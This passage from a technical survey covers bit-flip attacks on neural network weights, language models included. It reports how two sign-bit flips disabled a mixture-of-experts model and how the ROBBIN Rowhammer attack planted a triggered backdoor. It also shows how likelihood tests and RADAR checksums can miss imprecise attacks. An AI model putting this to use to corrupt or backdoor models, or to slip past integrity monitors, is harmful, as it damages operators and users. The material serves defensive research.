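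Some features of the mask come from the method of attack, not from the network. If the attack flips only one bit per page, no two changed weights can share a block of 4,096. The mask also depends on whether the attacker avoids unplanned flips. More than 60% of the vulnerable pages had at least two susceptible cells, and extra flips weakened the attack, so Yao and colleagues took care to flip only the planned bits. A less careful attacker would leave additional flips wherever the memory was weak, and the mask would look more like the result of a memory fault.

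### Language models and the floating-point sign bit

Progressive bit search repeatedly runs the network and computes gradients, which takes a lot of computation for a large language model. Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv (2025), in *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization*, tested a method that requires no data and doesn't run the model. It flips the sign bits of the largest weights, usually from the early layers.

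Two such flips reduced the accuracy of Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking from 78% to 0% on 50 mathematics questions. This model is a mixture of experts, so each token passes through only a few of its many sub-networks, or experts. The flips were in two different experts, but they still made the model repeat the same sentence endlessly. When Galil and colleagues instead flipped 27 random sign bits in the early layers, accuracy was still 70%.

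Other language models needed more flips. The same rule took 14 flips to disable Qwen3-4B and 32 to disable Nemotron Nano 8B. A variant that runs the model once on random input to rank the weights needed 4 and 17 flips, respectively, with a loss of at least 95% of accuracy in each case.

These results are for floating-point weights. The journal version, which Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv published in 2026 under the same title, names the 32-bit and 16-bit floating-point formats and bfloat16, another 16-bit format, as the relevant ones. In all of them, flipping the sign bit turns $w$ into $-w$:

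$$|\Delta w| = 2|w| \quad \text{(floating point)}, \qquad |\Delta w| = 128\,s \quad \text{(8-bit fixed point)}.$$

In floating point, the largest weights therefore change most, which is why the rule selects them. Their magnitudes stay the same, so a list of weight magnitudes would look normal after the attack. In fixed point, the size of the change doesn't depend on the weight, but the weight's magnitude usually changes a great deal. Turning a fixed-point weight into its exact negative usually takes more than one bit flip. For example, the codes for 85 and −85, 0101 0101 and 1010 1011, differ in seven bits.

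The two-flip experiments didn't test an 8-bit language model, which may need more flips. A top-bit flip usually changes an 8-bit weight by about the size of the largest weight in its group, while negating the largest weight in floating point changes it by twice as much.

Galil and colleagues compare attacks on image classifiers that they describe as 8-bit, and report that one bit flip removes 99.4% of ResNet-50's accuracy. However, the paper's appendix gives identical results for the same networks at full precision. It is unclear which format the numbers belong to, so they are weak evidence about integer weights.

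Exponent bits increase the difference between the formats. Flipping one chosen exponent bit in the early layers reduced all three language models to 0%, and flipping one at random reduced Qwen3-30B-A3B to 6%. Integer weights have no exponent bits, although their scale factors often do.

The 2025 attacks on compiled networks, covered in the previous section, flip bits in program code, so they do not appear in the difference mask of the weights.

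### Where in the network the flips fall

Li and colleagues describe the flips in their attacks as scattered. They divided the weights into groups and found that small groups rarely contained several of the ten flips. Changed weights are therefore seldom close together, though attacks may still affect some layers more than others.

In several networks, the flips chosen by an attack are concentrated in certain layers. Rakin and colleagues needed 15 flips to attack VGG-16, and 9 of them were in the first six layers. When they confined the attack to the first layer, 20 flips reduced accuracy to 10.06%, but 20 flips in the last layer left it at 84.61%. They attribute the difference to errors growing as they pass through later layers. Yao and colleagues found flips concentrated in both the first and the last few layers, and all three flips that disabled their VGG-11 were in its last three layers.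 Rakin and colleagues report that flips are spread more evenly in ResNets.

Floating-point networks show similar differences. In ShuffleNetV2, an image classifier, one sign flip in the first ten layers removed 93.9% of the accuracy, while one in the last ten removed 0.01%. Among the language models, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Nemotron Nano were most vulnerable in their first five blocks of layers, but Qwen3-4B was more vulnerable when the attack could target any layer.

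A monitor with time to check only part of a network might start with the first and last layers, but it could not rely on a short list of critical bits. Yao and colleagues ran their search for ten rounds on VGG-16, each time excluding the bits found in earlier rounds. The attack remained about as effective because the search kept finding other bits.

Galil and colleagues got better results by protecting far more weights. ResNet-50 normally lost 93.87% of its accuracy after ten flips found by progressive bit search. Protecting the 250 weights that their own rule ranked highest reduced the loss to 39.08%, and protecting 250,000, or about 1% of the network, reduced it to 1.30%. MobileNet-V2 still lost 44.3% with that level of protection.

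### Changes written as new values

Fine-tuning continues a network's training on new examples and usually changes many weights slightly. Direct editing applies a calculated correction to the weights of one or a few layers, for example to change a particular answer. After either change, quantising the network again replaces the old integers with new ones. The mask of changed bits follows from rounding and binary arithmetic, because nobody chooses individual bits.

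Suppose the scale factor $s$ stays the same and a weight moves by an amount $\delta$ smaller than one step. The stored integer changes only if the weight crosses a rounding boundary. If the weight is equally likely to lie anywhere between two boundaries, the probability is

$$P(q \text{ changes}) = \frac{|\delta|}{s},$$

and the integer then moves by exactly one step. With a scale factor of 0.005, a shift of 0.0005 changes one integer in ten and leaves the others as they were.

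Adding 1 to a binary number flips the bottom bit. If that bit was 1, the addition carries into the next bit, and so on until it reaches a 0. The mask of a one-step change is therefore always an unbroken run of 1s that starts at the bottom bit:

| Change | Codes | Difference mask | Bits changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 84 to 85 | 0101 0100 to 0101 0101 | 0000 0001 | 1 |
| 85 to 86 | 0101 0101 to 0101 0110 | 0000 0011 | 2 |
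| 63 to 64 | 0011 1111 to 0100 0000 | 0111 1111 | 7 |
| −1 to 0 | 1111 1111 to 0000 0000 | 1111 1111 | 8 |

Counting from −128 up to 127 takes 255 steps. The bottom bit changes at every step, the next bit at 127 of them, the one after that at 63, and so on up to the top bit, which changes once. The average number of changed bits per step is

$$\frac{255 + 127 + 63 + 31 + 15 + 7 + 3 + 1}{255} = \frac{502}{255} \approx 1.97 .$$

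The only step that changes the top bit is the one between −1 and 0. Averaged over all values, that is one step in 255, but real weights are concentrated around zero. If a layer's weights follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ steps, the share of one-step changes that cross between −1 and 0 is about

$$\frac{1}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}} \approx \frac{0.4}{\sigma}.$$

For $\sigma = 20$ this is 2%, five times the plain average. In a 4-bit layer with $\sigma = 2.5$, it is 16%. Fine-tuning therefore changes the top bit much more often at 4 bits, where top-bit changes also make up a smaller share of the changes in deliberate attacks.

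Requantisation may also change the scale factor. Suppose fine-tuning raises the largest weight in a layer by 1%, from 0.635 to 0.64135. The scale factor also rises by 1%, so each unchanged weight maps to a value about 1% smaller before rounding. An integer of 10 then has about a 10% chance of changing, while an integer of 100 almost certainly becomes 99. With $\sigma = 20$, about 16% of the layer's integers move by one step.

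A larger change of scale alters most of the integers but hardly changes the top bit plane, because rescaling doesn't alter a weight's sign. Going from 0.005 to 0.004, as in the earlier example where 85 became 106, multiplies the values by 1.25 before rounding and changes more than nine in ten integers. The top bit changes only for some tiny negative weights. For instance, −0.0023 is −0.46 steps at the old scale and rounds to 0, but at the new scale it is −0.575 steps and rounds to −1, which flips all eight bits. Rescaling is easy to recognise because a plot of new integers against old ones gives a straight line whose slope is the ratio of the two scale factors.

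Here is how the different changes compare in a layer of one million weights with $\sigma = 20$. The first row uses the results of Li and colleagues, and the others are calculated from the formulas above:

| Change | Weights changed | Top bits changed | Size of the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack with ten flips | 10 | 9 or 10 | Mostly 128 steps |
| Fine-tuning, each weight shifted by a tenth of a step | 100,000 | 2,000 | 1 step |
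| Scale factor raised by 1% | 160,000 | 100 | 1 step |
| Scale factor changed from 0.005 to 0.004 | Over 900,000 | 2,000 | About a quarter of the old value |

Light fine-tuning changes 2,000 top bits, while an attack that destroys the network changes only ten, so counting changed top bits makes fine-tuning look far more serious than the attack. The percentage of changed weights whose top bit changed ranks them correctly, at over 90% for the attack and 2% for fine-tuning. But if both happen to the same layer, this percentage doesn't reveal the attack, because ten more top-bit changes barely raise it.

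Checking each weight's whole mask separates most of these cases. A mask of 1000 0000 always means the weight moved 128 steps, but a mask of 1111 1111 is ambiguous because inverting all eight bits turns $q$ into $-q-1$. That is a move of one step for 0 and −1, but 201 steps for 100. With a full trusted copy, it is simplest to subtract the old integer from the new one and count the top-bit changes that also moved the weight a long way.

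The mask doesn't show how somebody made the change. Replacing a 3 with −125 in a model file leaves the same single 1 in the mask as flipping the top bit with Rowhammer. The number of layers changed can help distinguish fine-tuning, which usually affects many, from an edit to a single layer. But somebody who edits the file and makes only a few large changes can produce exactly the same mask as a bit-flip attack.

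## Random memory errors and how to tell them from an attack

Failing memory can also leave a difference mask with a few isolated 1s. Radiation, worn cells and low supply voltage all flip bits regardless of what those bits do in the network. An attacker chooses bits for their effect, so the positions of the flips give some evidence of their cause. The strength of that evidence depends on how well a model of random errors describes real memory.

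### The independent-flip model

The simplest model gives every stored bit the same probability $p$ of flipping, regardless of what happens to the other bits. This probability is the bit-error rate. In a layer with $N$ bits, the number of flips $K$ then follows a binomial distribution:

$$P(K = k) = \binom{N}{k} p^k (1-p)^{N-k}, \qquad E[K] = Np .$$

One million 8-bit weights contain 8 million bits. At a bit-error rate of one in a million, eight bits flip on average, and the count falls between 3 and 14 about 97% of the time.

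Each bit plane holds an eighth of the bits, so on average it receives an eighth of the flips. Two flips rarely hit the same weight. Eight bits form 28 pairs, so the expected number of weights with at least two flips is about $28p^2 \times 10^6$, or 0.00003. Independent errors at this rate are a very poor explanation for a mask with several 1s in one weight.

The planes receive equal numbers of flips but very unequal shares of the numerical damage. A flip of bit $j$ moves the integer by $2^j$ steps, which is $4^j$ when squared. Leaving out the rare double flips, the expected squared change per weight is

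$$E[(\Delta q)^2] \approx p \sum_{j=0}^{7} 4^j = 21{,}845\,p .$$

The squared changes from flipping each bit of an 8-bit weight, measured in steps, add up to 21,845. The top bit contributes 16,384 of this total, or three quarters, but half of all random flips move a weight by eight steps or fewer.

Rounding a weight to the nearest integer causes an average squared error of 1/12 of a squared step. Random flips add the same amount when $p$ is about $3.8 \times 10^{-6}$, or roughly 30 flips per million weights. The two aren't equally harmful, because rounding spreads the error over all the weights and flips concentrate it in a few. Still, the comparison suggests why a network that stays accurate after quantisation can also stay accurate after a few random flips.

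### How many random flips a network tolerates

In a 2019 experiment by Rakin and colleagues, 100 random bit flips, a bit-error rate of about one in a million, lowered ResNet-18's accuracy by about 0.6 percentage points. Yao and colleagues also flipped 100 random bits, in an 8-bit ResNet-20, and accuracy fell by less than 1%, even though the error rate was about 40 times as high because the network is much smaller. They also report that a single random flip in a quantised network had no observable effect on accuracy 99% of the time.

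Higher error rates do reduce accuracy, by an amount that depends on the scale factor. *Harden Deep Neural Networks Against Fault Injections Through Weight Scaling* (Fuengfusin and Tamukoh, 2024) tested an 8-bit fixed-point format with a range from −2 to just under 2. At a bit-error rate of one in 10,000, ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 72.26% to 14.38% when the largest weight in each layer was 1.0, about half the available range. When the weights were scaled up to fill the range, accuracy at the same error rate was 68.80%. Flipping a given bit changes the stored integer by the same amount in both cases, but that change is about half as large relative to the scaled-up weights.

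Training can raise the tolerance further. In *Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness*, Stutz, Chandramoorthy and colleagues (2021) studied chips that save energy by running their memory (SRAM) at a voltage so low that some bits fail. They limited the size of the weights during training, which makes the network rely on more of them, and injected random bit errors as it learned. On CIFAR-10, this allowed energy savings of roughly 20% with 8-bit weights, while test error rose by less than 0.8 percentage points. With 4-bit weights, the savings were roughly 30% and test error rose by less than 2 points. According to their voltage measurements, tolerating a bit-error rate of 1% would save about 30% of the SRAM energy. At that rate, a million 8-bit weights have 80,000 flipped bits, 10,000 of them in the weights' most significant bits.

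Floating-point networks fail at far lower bit-flip rates. In *RangeGuard*, Ko, Yeon and colleagues (2026) injected random flips into networks with bfloat16 weights and activations, running 100 trials at each rate.

| Network and format | Random errors | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, 8-bit integer | 100 flips, about $10^{-6}$ | 0.6 points lost |
| ResNet-20, 8-bit integer | 100 flips, about $5 \times 10^{-5}$ | Under 1% lost |
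| ResNet-50, 8-bit fixed point, half of range used | $10^{-4}$ | 72.26% down to 14.38% |
| ResNet-50, 8-bit fixed point, full range used | $10^{-4}$ | 72.26% down to 68.80% |
| ResNet-50, bfloat16 | $10^{-7}$ | Most trials near zero |
| Llama-3.1-8B, bfloat16 | $10^{-9}$ | All trials at chance level |

The exponent bits account for most of this difference. When Ko and colleagues confined the errors to one bit position at a time in Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, errors in the sign and mantissa bits did little harm until the error rate reached $10^{-5}$, but errors in the exponent bits sometimes broke the model at $10^{-12}$. Fixed-point weights have no exponent bits, so an 8-bit fixed-point language model may tolerate more random errors than these figures suggest, provided its scale factors stay intact.

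### How real memory departs from the model

In real chips, some cells are much weaker than others, but the independent-flip model assumes that all cells are equally likely to fail. *Spatial Variation-Aware Read Disturbance Defenses* (2024), a study of real DRAM chips, found that the rate of errors caused by repeated access varies significantly between rows of the same chip and between memory modules. Low-voltage errors also recur in the same cells. According to Stutz and colleagues, a bit that fails at one voltage is likely to fail at every lower voltage, so lowering the voltage adds 1s to the mask and keeps the earlier ones.

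The model also does not account for the direction of a flip. Stutz and colleagues note that a faulty cell may turn 1 into 0 more readily than 0 into 1, or the reverse. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (2026) describes the location and flip direction of cells vulnerable to Rowhammer as specific to each device.

Memory errors that favor one flip direction hit the top bit about as often as errors that don't. In two's complement, the codes for $q$ and $-q-1$ differ in every bit, so a layer with weights spread evenly around zero has about as many 1s as 0s in every plane. If errors only turn 1s into 0s, about an eighth of them therefore still hit the top plane. Those top-bit flips all raise negative weights, as did most top-bit flips in the simulated attacks on ResNet-18, so a mask in which every flip goes from 1 to 0 is weak evidence of an attack.

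Bursts are a bigger problem for the model. Ko and colleagues list faults that can corrupt one bit, two adjacent bits, up to 16 bits, up to 32 bits or a whole block at once. A 32-bit fault covers four neighbouring 8-bit weights. *Cerberus* (2026), a design for error correction in memory, describes modern DRAM errors as increasingly multi-bit and close together, with up to 16 wrong bits in one DDR5 access. In neutron-beam tests on GPU memory, reported in *Characterizing and Mitigating Soft Errors in GPU DRAM*, the bits in a multi-bit error tended to lie near each other.

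How often such bursts occur is less certain. Beigi, Cao and colleagues (2024) published a corrigendum to their field study of DDR4 memory after finding a bug in how they decoded error addresses. The bug made some errors in one column appear to lie in two, so they had counted some single-bit faults as two-bit faults. The corrected share of single-bit faults is higher, which brings DDR4 somewhat closer to the independent-flip model.

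For 8-bit weights, the most important error pattern is a fault along a column of the memory array. According to *Cerberus*, such a fault typically flips one bit per access. If the memory stores each weight's bits in order, one faulty column affects the same bit position in every weight stored across it. Stutz and colleagues show measurements from two chips. Errors on the first look almost random, but those on the second line up along columns.

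### Error rates in data-centre GPUs

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) collected logs from 10,693 GPUs in three supercomputers, covering 67.77 million GPU-hours, for *Understanding the Landscape of Ampere GPU Memory Errors*. The GPUs use an error-correcting code (ECC), extra stored bits that let the hardware repair one flipped bit in a word and detect two. The logs count the errors that the hardware detected using these bits.

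On the Delta supercomputer, Zhu and colleagues counted 173,936 single-bit errors in 388 days, an average of 448 a day. However, 70.88% of days had none, and 65% of all the errors occurred on 14 August 2023. If errors arrived independently at a constant rate, the probability of a day without any would be about $10^{-195}$. The errors were also concentrated in a few GPUs. Only about 4.7% of the GPUs on Delta and a second system, Perlmutter, had single-bit errors, and on each of the three systems studied, fewer than 0.53% of GPUs had double-bit errors.

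Error rates differed so much between systems that the rate on one is a poor guide to the rate on another. The third system, Polaris, had a double-bit error rate more than 2,500 times that of Delta. Zhu and colleagues found no strong correlation with temperature, power or utilisation.

*Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) covers a longer period on Delta. The researchers recorded 38,905 memory errors that the hardware had failed to contain, and one GPU produced 99% of them. One error persisted for 17 days and generated over a million log entries. Single-bit errors don't appear in their data because the ECC corrects them automatically. A later version of the study, *Story of Two GPUs* (2025), reports that the mean time between memory errors is 3.2 times shorter on the newer H100 GPUs than on the A100.

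Ko and colleagues cite figures from Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,384 H100 GPUs. Uncorrectable memory errors interrupted the job 72 times in 54 days, or once every 18 hours. At that rate, a single GPU would average one interruption every 34 years of operation, and a server with eight such GPUs would average one about every four years.

We can't confirm from these logs that an eighth of random flips hit the top plane, because the logs record when and where errors happened but not which bit of a weight changed. The logged errors are also ones that ECC caught. On hardware with ECC, an isolated accidental flip should never reach the network, so any flips that appear in a difference mask are not a typical sample of memory errors. A later section covers how Rowhammer gets past ECC.

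### A likelihood-ratio test

The difference between one top-bit flip in eight and nine in ten can serve as a test. Bayes' rule gives the odds of an attack after seeing the mask:

$$\frac{P(\text{attack} \mid \text{mask})}{P(\text{error} \mid \text{mask})} = \frac{P(\text{attack})}{P(\text{error})} \times \frac{P(\text{mask} \mid \text{attack})}{P(\text{mask} \mid \text{error})} .$$

The first factor on the right is the prior odds, the odds before anyone looked at the mask. The second is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the mask is under one explanation than under the other.

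The detectors described so far show that weights have changed, but not why. The numbers below are our own calculation from published attack counts, not measurements of a detector's performance.

In the simulated attacks on the 8-bit ResNet-18, 913 of 1,000 flips hit the top bit. A random error does so with probability 1/8. One top-bit flip therefore favours an attack by

$$\frac{0.913}{0.125} \approx 7.3 \text{ to } 1,$$

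and one flip anywhere else favours a memory error by $0.875/0.087$, or about 10 to 1. If flips are independent under both explanations, the ratios multiply. For $n$ flips with $k$ in the top plane,

$$\Lambda = \left(\frac{0.913}{0.125}\right)^{k} \left(\frac{0.087}{0.875}\right)^{n-k} .$$

Suppose an operator expects one attack for every 999 memory errors. This prior is only an illustration, because nobody logs attacks the way data centres log faults.

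| Top-bit flips | Other flips | Likelihood ratio | Probability of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 7.3 to 1 for attack | 0.7% |
| 3 | 0 | 390 to 1 for attack | 28% |
| 4 | 0 | 2,800 to 1 for attack | 74% |
| 5 | 0 | 21,000 to 1 for attack | 95% |
| 9 | 1 | 5.9 million to 1 for attack | 99.98% |
| 5 | 5 | 5 to 1 for error | 0.02% |
| 1 | 9 | 140 million to 1 for error | Practically zero |

A single top-bit flip is almost no reason to suspect an attack, because memory errors are so much more common in this example. Ten flips with nine in the top plane are overwhelming evidence if the assumptions hold. The probability that independent random errors put at least nine of ten flips there is

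$$\frac{10 \times 7 + 1}{8^{10}} \approx 6.6 \times 10^{-8},$$

or 6.6 in 100 million.

The test does not use the number of flips, which would be informative only if the operator knew the error rate. That is a poor assumption, because error rates differ more than a thousandfold between supercomputers.

A comparison between two explanations can favour one even when both fit badly, as in the row with five top-bit flips and five others. The ratio slightly favours a memory error, but random errors produce this split only 0.4% of the time, and an attack like those on ResNet-18 produces it 0.08% of the time. The operator should look for a third explanation instead of accepting the better of these two.

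Using another attack count changes the result less than one might expect. In the larger set of simulated attacks, 80.4% of weight changes hit the top bit. If flips hit the top bit at that rate, nine top-bit flips out of ten favour an attack by 4.2 million to 1. The ResNet-20 figures are harder to use because all 1,000 flips in those attacks hit the top bit. Taken literally, that share would mean that one flip elsewhere rules out an attack. A usable test therefore has to allow some probability for flips that the simulations never produced.

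### When the flips are not independent

Multiplying the ratios is safe only if each flip provides new evidence. A column fault breaks this assumption badly. Suppose a mask has ten flips, all in the top plane. The independent model favours an attack by about 430 million to 1. But if one faulty column caused all ten, they had to share a bit position, and the probability that this position was the top bit is 1/8. An attack like those on ResNet-18 puts all ten flips in the top plane with probability $0.913^{10}$, or 0.40. The ratio is then

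$$\frac{0.40}{0.125} \approx 3.2 \text{ to } 1 .$$

The operator doesn't know in advance whether a fault ran along a column, so the error model should include both column faults and other faults. If one in a hundred multi-bit faults runs along a column, ten top-bit flips favour an attack by about 320 to 1. With the earlier prior, the probability of attack is then 24%, whereas the independent model would make it practically certain. Column faults have this much effect despite being rare because other faults almost never produce this pattern of flips.

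Physical addresses can help distinguish a memory fault from an attack. A column fault puts all the flips in one column of one memory bank, whereas the flips found by progressive bit search are scattered through the network. To check for this pattern, the operator has to translate each weight's position in the file into a location on the chip. Memory controllers may scramble data before storing it. Yao and colleagues observed that scrambling can reverse the direction of a flip after a reboot but leaves its location unchanged, so location is a more reliable clue than direction.

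The attack's flips may not be independent either. Progressive bit search chooses each flip based on the earlier ones, and the 1,000 flips came from 100 runs on one network, so they provide less information than 1,000 independent observations would.

The test also cannot show whether errors were caused deliberately. Stutz and colleagues point out that an attacker could lower a chip's voltage on purpose. The pattern of the resulting errors would depend on the memory, so the test would classify them as accidental.

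### An attack that uses the chip's own flips

Most published attacks begin with a list of bits to flip and then try to make the memory flip them. *ROBBIN* (Roy, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead starts with a map of all the bits that Rowhammer flips on a particular chip. The attacker then chooses which parts of the network to place in which weak areas of memory, taking every resulting flip into account. The goal is a backdoor that leaves the network working normally except when an image contains a small trigger pattern.

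Roy and colleagues tested the attack on three DDR4 memory modules with networks trained on CIFAR-10. The attack made 8-bit networks assign about 90% or more of the images with the trigger to the attacker's chosen class. The average accuracy of ResNet-20 on ordinary images fell from 90.73% to 85.4%, a drop small enough for a casual check to miss. Part of the attack's success came from the trigger alone. On one module, the unmodified 8-bit ResNet-20 assigned 62% of triggered images to the chosen class, compared with 95% after the attack.

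| 8-bit network | Module A | Module B | Module C |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 70 flips in 16 pages | 86 flips in 14 pages | 79 flips in 13 pages |
| VGG-16 | 201 flips in 48 pages | 391 flips in 23 pages | 434 flips in 22 pages |

The memory pages are 4 KiB each. Roy and colleagues don't report the flips by bit position, so it is unclear how many hit the top bit. One reason to expect a smaller share than in the simulated attacks is that the chip determines which cells flip. Another is that the formula they print for ranking pages gives a top-bit flip half the weight of a bottom-bit flip with the same gradient. However, the final choice among the best-ranked pages depends on running the altered network, which could still favour useful top-bit flips.

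If the attack left 80 flips spread evenly over the planes, with 10 in the top one, the test would give odds of more than $10^{61}$ to 1 in favour of a memory error. Even with 40 of the 80 flips in the top plane, the odds would be about 360,000 to 1. An operator who trusted these odds would replace the memory module and stop investigating.

Ordinary Rowhammer attacks can also be hard to tell from random errors if they aren't precise. Roy and colleagues repeated an earlier attack that plans only one flip per page. For VGG-16 on module B, it left 3,409 flips in 112 pages. At most 112 of those flips (3.3%) were planned, and the rest depended on the chip. If every planned flip hit a top bit and the others were spread evenly across bit positions, about 15% of all the flips would be in top bits, close to the 12.5% expected from random errors.

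Clustering is some evidence against the independent-flip model. Seventy independent flips landing at random on the 66 pages of the 8-bit ResNet-20 would touch about 43 of them, but the attack on module A touched only 16. Weak rows and bursts also produce clusters, so this result rules out evenly scattered errors but does not identify an attacker.

### Comparing the flips with a map of weak cells

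The same kind of map that the attack uses could help a defender. Roy and colleagues cite an estimate that only 0.05% of memory cells are vulnerable to Rowhammer. An error that strikes cells at random would hit one of them with probability 0.0005. If a flip caused by Rowhammer always hits a cell on the map, each match favours Rowhammer by

$$\frac{1}{0.0005} = 2{,}000 \text{ to } 1 .$$

This is much stronger evidence than the 7.3 to 1 from a top-bit flip, and it doesn't depend on which bits the attacker wanted to flip. Under these assumptions, two matches favour Rowhammer by 4 million to 1.

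Cells vulnerable to Rowhammer may also be more likely to fail for other reasons, which would lower the calculated ratio. The share of vulnerable cells differs widely between devices, so the map has to come from the machine in question. In the three modules that Roy and colleagues tested, the share of pages with at least one vulnerable cell ranged from 7.1% to 60.9%. A match shows that Rowhammer probably caused the flips, but it doesn't identify the program responsible.

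The operator also has to record the mask before restarting anything. The flips from such an attack exist only in the copy of the network in main memory, so reloading the file from disk restores the original weights and leaves nothing to compare with the map. A permanently faulty cell, however, can corrupt the new copy as well. A flip that returns at the same physical address after a reload, with no other program running, therefore points towards faulty memory.

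### Ruling out requantisation and weighing the damage

Benign requantisation also changes top bits, but the test does not account for it. In the earlier example of light fine-tuning, top bits make up only about 1% of changed bits, so the test would wrongly report a memory error with very high confidence. The operator should first look for the patterns that fine-tuning and rescaling leave, and apply the test only to changes that neither pattern explains.

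The effect on accuracy provides further evidence. Experiments by Yao and colleagues suggest that about one random flip in a hundred visibly affects a quantised network, so ten flips that reduce a classifier to guessing are hard to explain as an accident. Multiplying this evidence by the ratio for top-bit flips would wrongly treat the two as independent, because the few random flips that cause harm are probably mostly top-bit flips.

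A small drop in accuracy, or none, doesn't rule out an attack either. A backdoor is meant to preserve accuracy on ordinary inputs, and Stutz and colleagues showed that training can also limit the damage from an attack meant to destroy accuracy. After up to 320 bit flips chosen by an attacker, their hardened network had a test error of 26.22%, compared with over 90% without the protection. Accuracy is therefore less useful for identifying the cause of bit flips when a network tolerates them well.

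## Short checksums over groups of weights

Guo and colleagues found that a SHA-256 check on every answer takes longer than the inference itself. A digest of a whole layer also can't be checked until the program has read all of the layer's weights. Designers of run-time checks want to test each small batch of weights as it arrives from main memory, before the network uses it.

Each group of weights needs its own trusted record, stored where Rowhammer can't reach it. That is usually memory on the processor chip, which is small. ResNet-18 has about 11.6 million weights, or 22,700 groups of 512. A SHA-256 digest for every group would take 726 KB, but the processor that Li and colleagues simulated for their detector, RADAR, has a second-level cache of 64 KB. RADAR keeps two bits per group, or 5.6 KB in total.

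A two-bit checksum has only four possible values, so many changes to the weights leave it unchanged. Li and colleagues accept this because nearly all the flips in their simulated attacks hit the top bit of a weight, and the checksum is chosen to respond to that bit. Hosseini, Liu and colleagues, in *Safeguarding the Intelligence of Neural Networks with Built-in Light-weight Integrity MArks (LIMA)*, also protect only the top bits.

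### How RADAR reduces a group to two bits

The owner runs the following calculation once on the original weights and stores the results on the chip. The device repeats the calculation whenever it fetches weights.

1. Spread neighbouring weights over different groups. With a distance of 8, the first group takes weights 0, 8, 16 and so on.
2. Reverse the sign of some weights, as a secret 16-bit key dictates. Each layer has its own key.
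3. Add up the group to get a sum $M$.
4. Keep two bits of the sum:

$$S_A = \lfloor M/256 \rfloor \bmod 2, \qquad S_B = \lfloor M/128 \rfloor \bmod 2 .$$

If either bit differs from the stored one, the device sets every weight in the group to zero. Most weights are close to zero, so this does much less harm than leaving in a weight that has moved 128 steps.

Take the group (5, −3, 12, 7), first without the key:

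| | Numbers added | $M$ | $S_A$ | $S_B$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5, −3, 12, 7 | 21 | 0 | 0 |
| Top bit of 5 flipped | −123, −3, 12, 7 | −107 | 1 | 1 |
| Top bits of 5 and −3 flipped | −123, 125, 12, 7 | 21 | 0 | 0 |
| Original, second weight negated | 5, 3, 12, 7 | 27 | 0 | 0 |
| Both flips, second weight negated | −123, −125, 12, 7 | −229 | 1 | 0 |

Flipping the top bit of 5 lowers the sum by 128, which always changes $S_B$. Flipping the top bit of −3 as well adds the 128 back, so the group passes the check. If the key negates the second weight, the two flips lower the sum by 256 in total. $S_B$ is then unchanged, but $S_A$ changes, so the check detects the flips.

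The key prevents an attacker from choosing a pair of flips that is certain to cancel, but it doesn't make cancellation rarer overall. With a random key, any two top-bit flips in the same group cancel with probability 1/2, whatever their directions. A plain sum would always detect two flips from 1 to 0, but with the key they go undetected half the time. Nearly all the top-bit flips in the simulated attacks on ResNet-18 were from 1 to 0, so the key slightly weakens the check against an ordinary attack.

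That benefit also depends on keeping the grouping secret. A group of 512 weights reuses a 16-bit key 32 times, so weights 16 places apart in the group share a key bit. An attacker who knew the grouping could pair those weights. Li and colleagues suggest a secret distance for each layer, but in their experiments they set it by a fixed rule, the group size plus an offset of 3. A real device would need distances that are harder to guess.

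### Flips below the top bit

A flip in bit $j$ changes the sum by $2^j$, and $S_B$ changes only if this carries the sum across a multiple of 128. Let $r$ be the remainder when $M$ is divided by 128. An increase of $2^j$ crosses a multiple if $r$ is at least $128 - 2^j$, and a decrease does so if $r$ is less than $2^j$. Either way, $2^j$ of the 128 possible remainders lead to a change. If all remainders are equally likely,

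$$P(S_B \text{ changes}) = \frac{2^j}{128}.$$

$S_A$ adds nothing for a single flip, because $\lfloor M/256 \rfloor$ can't change unless $\lfloor M/128 \rfloor$ does.

| Bit flipped | 7 (top) | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of detection | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 | 1/32 | 1/64 | 1/128 |

In the example, flipping bit 6 of the weight 5 changes it to 69 and raises the sum from 21 to 85, which leaves both checksum bits at 0. The assumption about remainders is reasonable for most layers. If weights have a standard deviation of 20 steps, the sum of just eight of them has a standard deviation of about 57, which is enough to spread the remainder almost evenly.

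Averaged over the eight bit positions, the chance of detection is just under 25%, so RADAR would miss about three out of four isolated memory errors. Li and colleagues leave random errors out of their threat model because these errors do little damage. The check also covers only the 8-bit weights, so a flip in a scale factor or a bias leaves every sum unchanged.

### What the 2021 tests found

Li and colleagues tested RADAR against ten-flip attacks on ResNet-18 and ResNet-20. On ResNet-18, it found 9.6 of the ten flips on average, which is about what the formula gives. In their attack counts, 913 of every 1,000 flips hit the top bit. If the other 87 all hit bit 6, RADAR should catch all 913 and half of the 87, for a total of about 957, or 9.6 per attack.

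Spreading neighbouring weights across different groups mattered more on the smaller ResNet-20. Without it, the number of flips detected fell from nearly ten with the smallest groups to about seven with groups of 64, because more groups contained two flips.

One alarm is enough to reveal an attack, so the chance of missing all ten flips is far lower than the chance of missing one. To measure it, Li and colleagues flipped ten random top bits in a layer of 512 weights, a million times over. With groups of 32, about one attack in 100,000 went unnoticed, and with groups of 16, one in a million. The second figure amounts to a single miss, but a rough count supports it. Ten flips can form five pairs in 945 ways. Each pair has a 1/32 chance of sharing one of the 32 groups and a 1/2 chance of cancelling there, so the probability is about

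$$945 \times \left(\frac{1}{64}\right)^5 \approx 9 \times 10^{-7}.$$

Zeroing the flagged groups restored much of the accuracy. After ten flips, ResNet-18 recovered to 60.69% with groups of 512 and 66.33% with groups of 128, compared with 69.79% before the attack. The figure in the paper's abstract is more than 69%, which is higher than any ten-flip result in its main table. ResNet-20 recovered to 81.07% with groups of 8, compared with 90.15% originally. Rahaman, Lobo and colleagues (2026), in *SANAI*, write that signature checks raise an alarm rather than repair the damage. RADAR makes a partial repair, recovering most of the accuracy but none of the original weights.

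Li and colleagues also compared RADAR with a CRC for each group, long enough to catch any one or two flips. They simulated both on an eight-core Arm processor:

| Network and check | Added time | Share of inference time | Storage |
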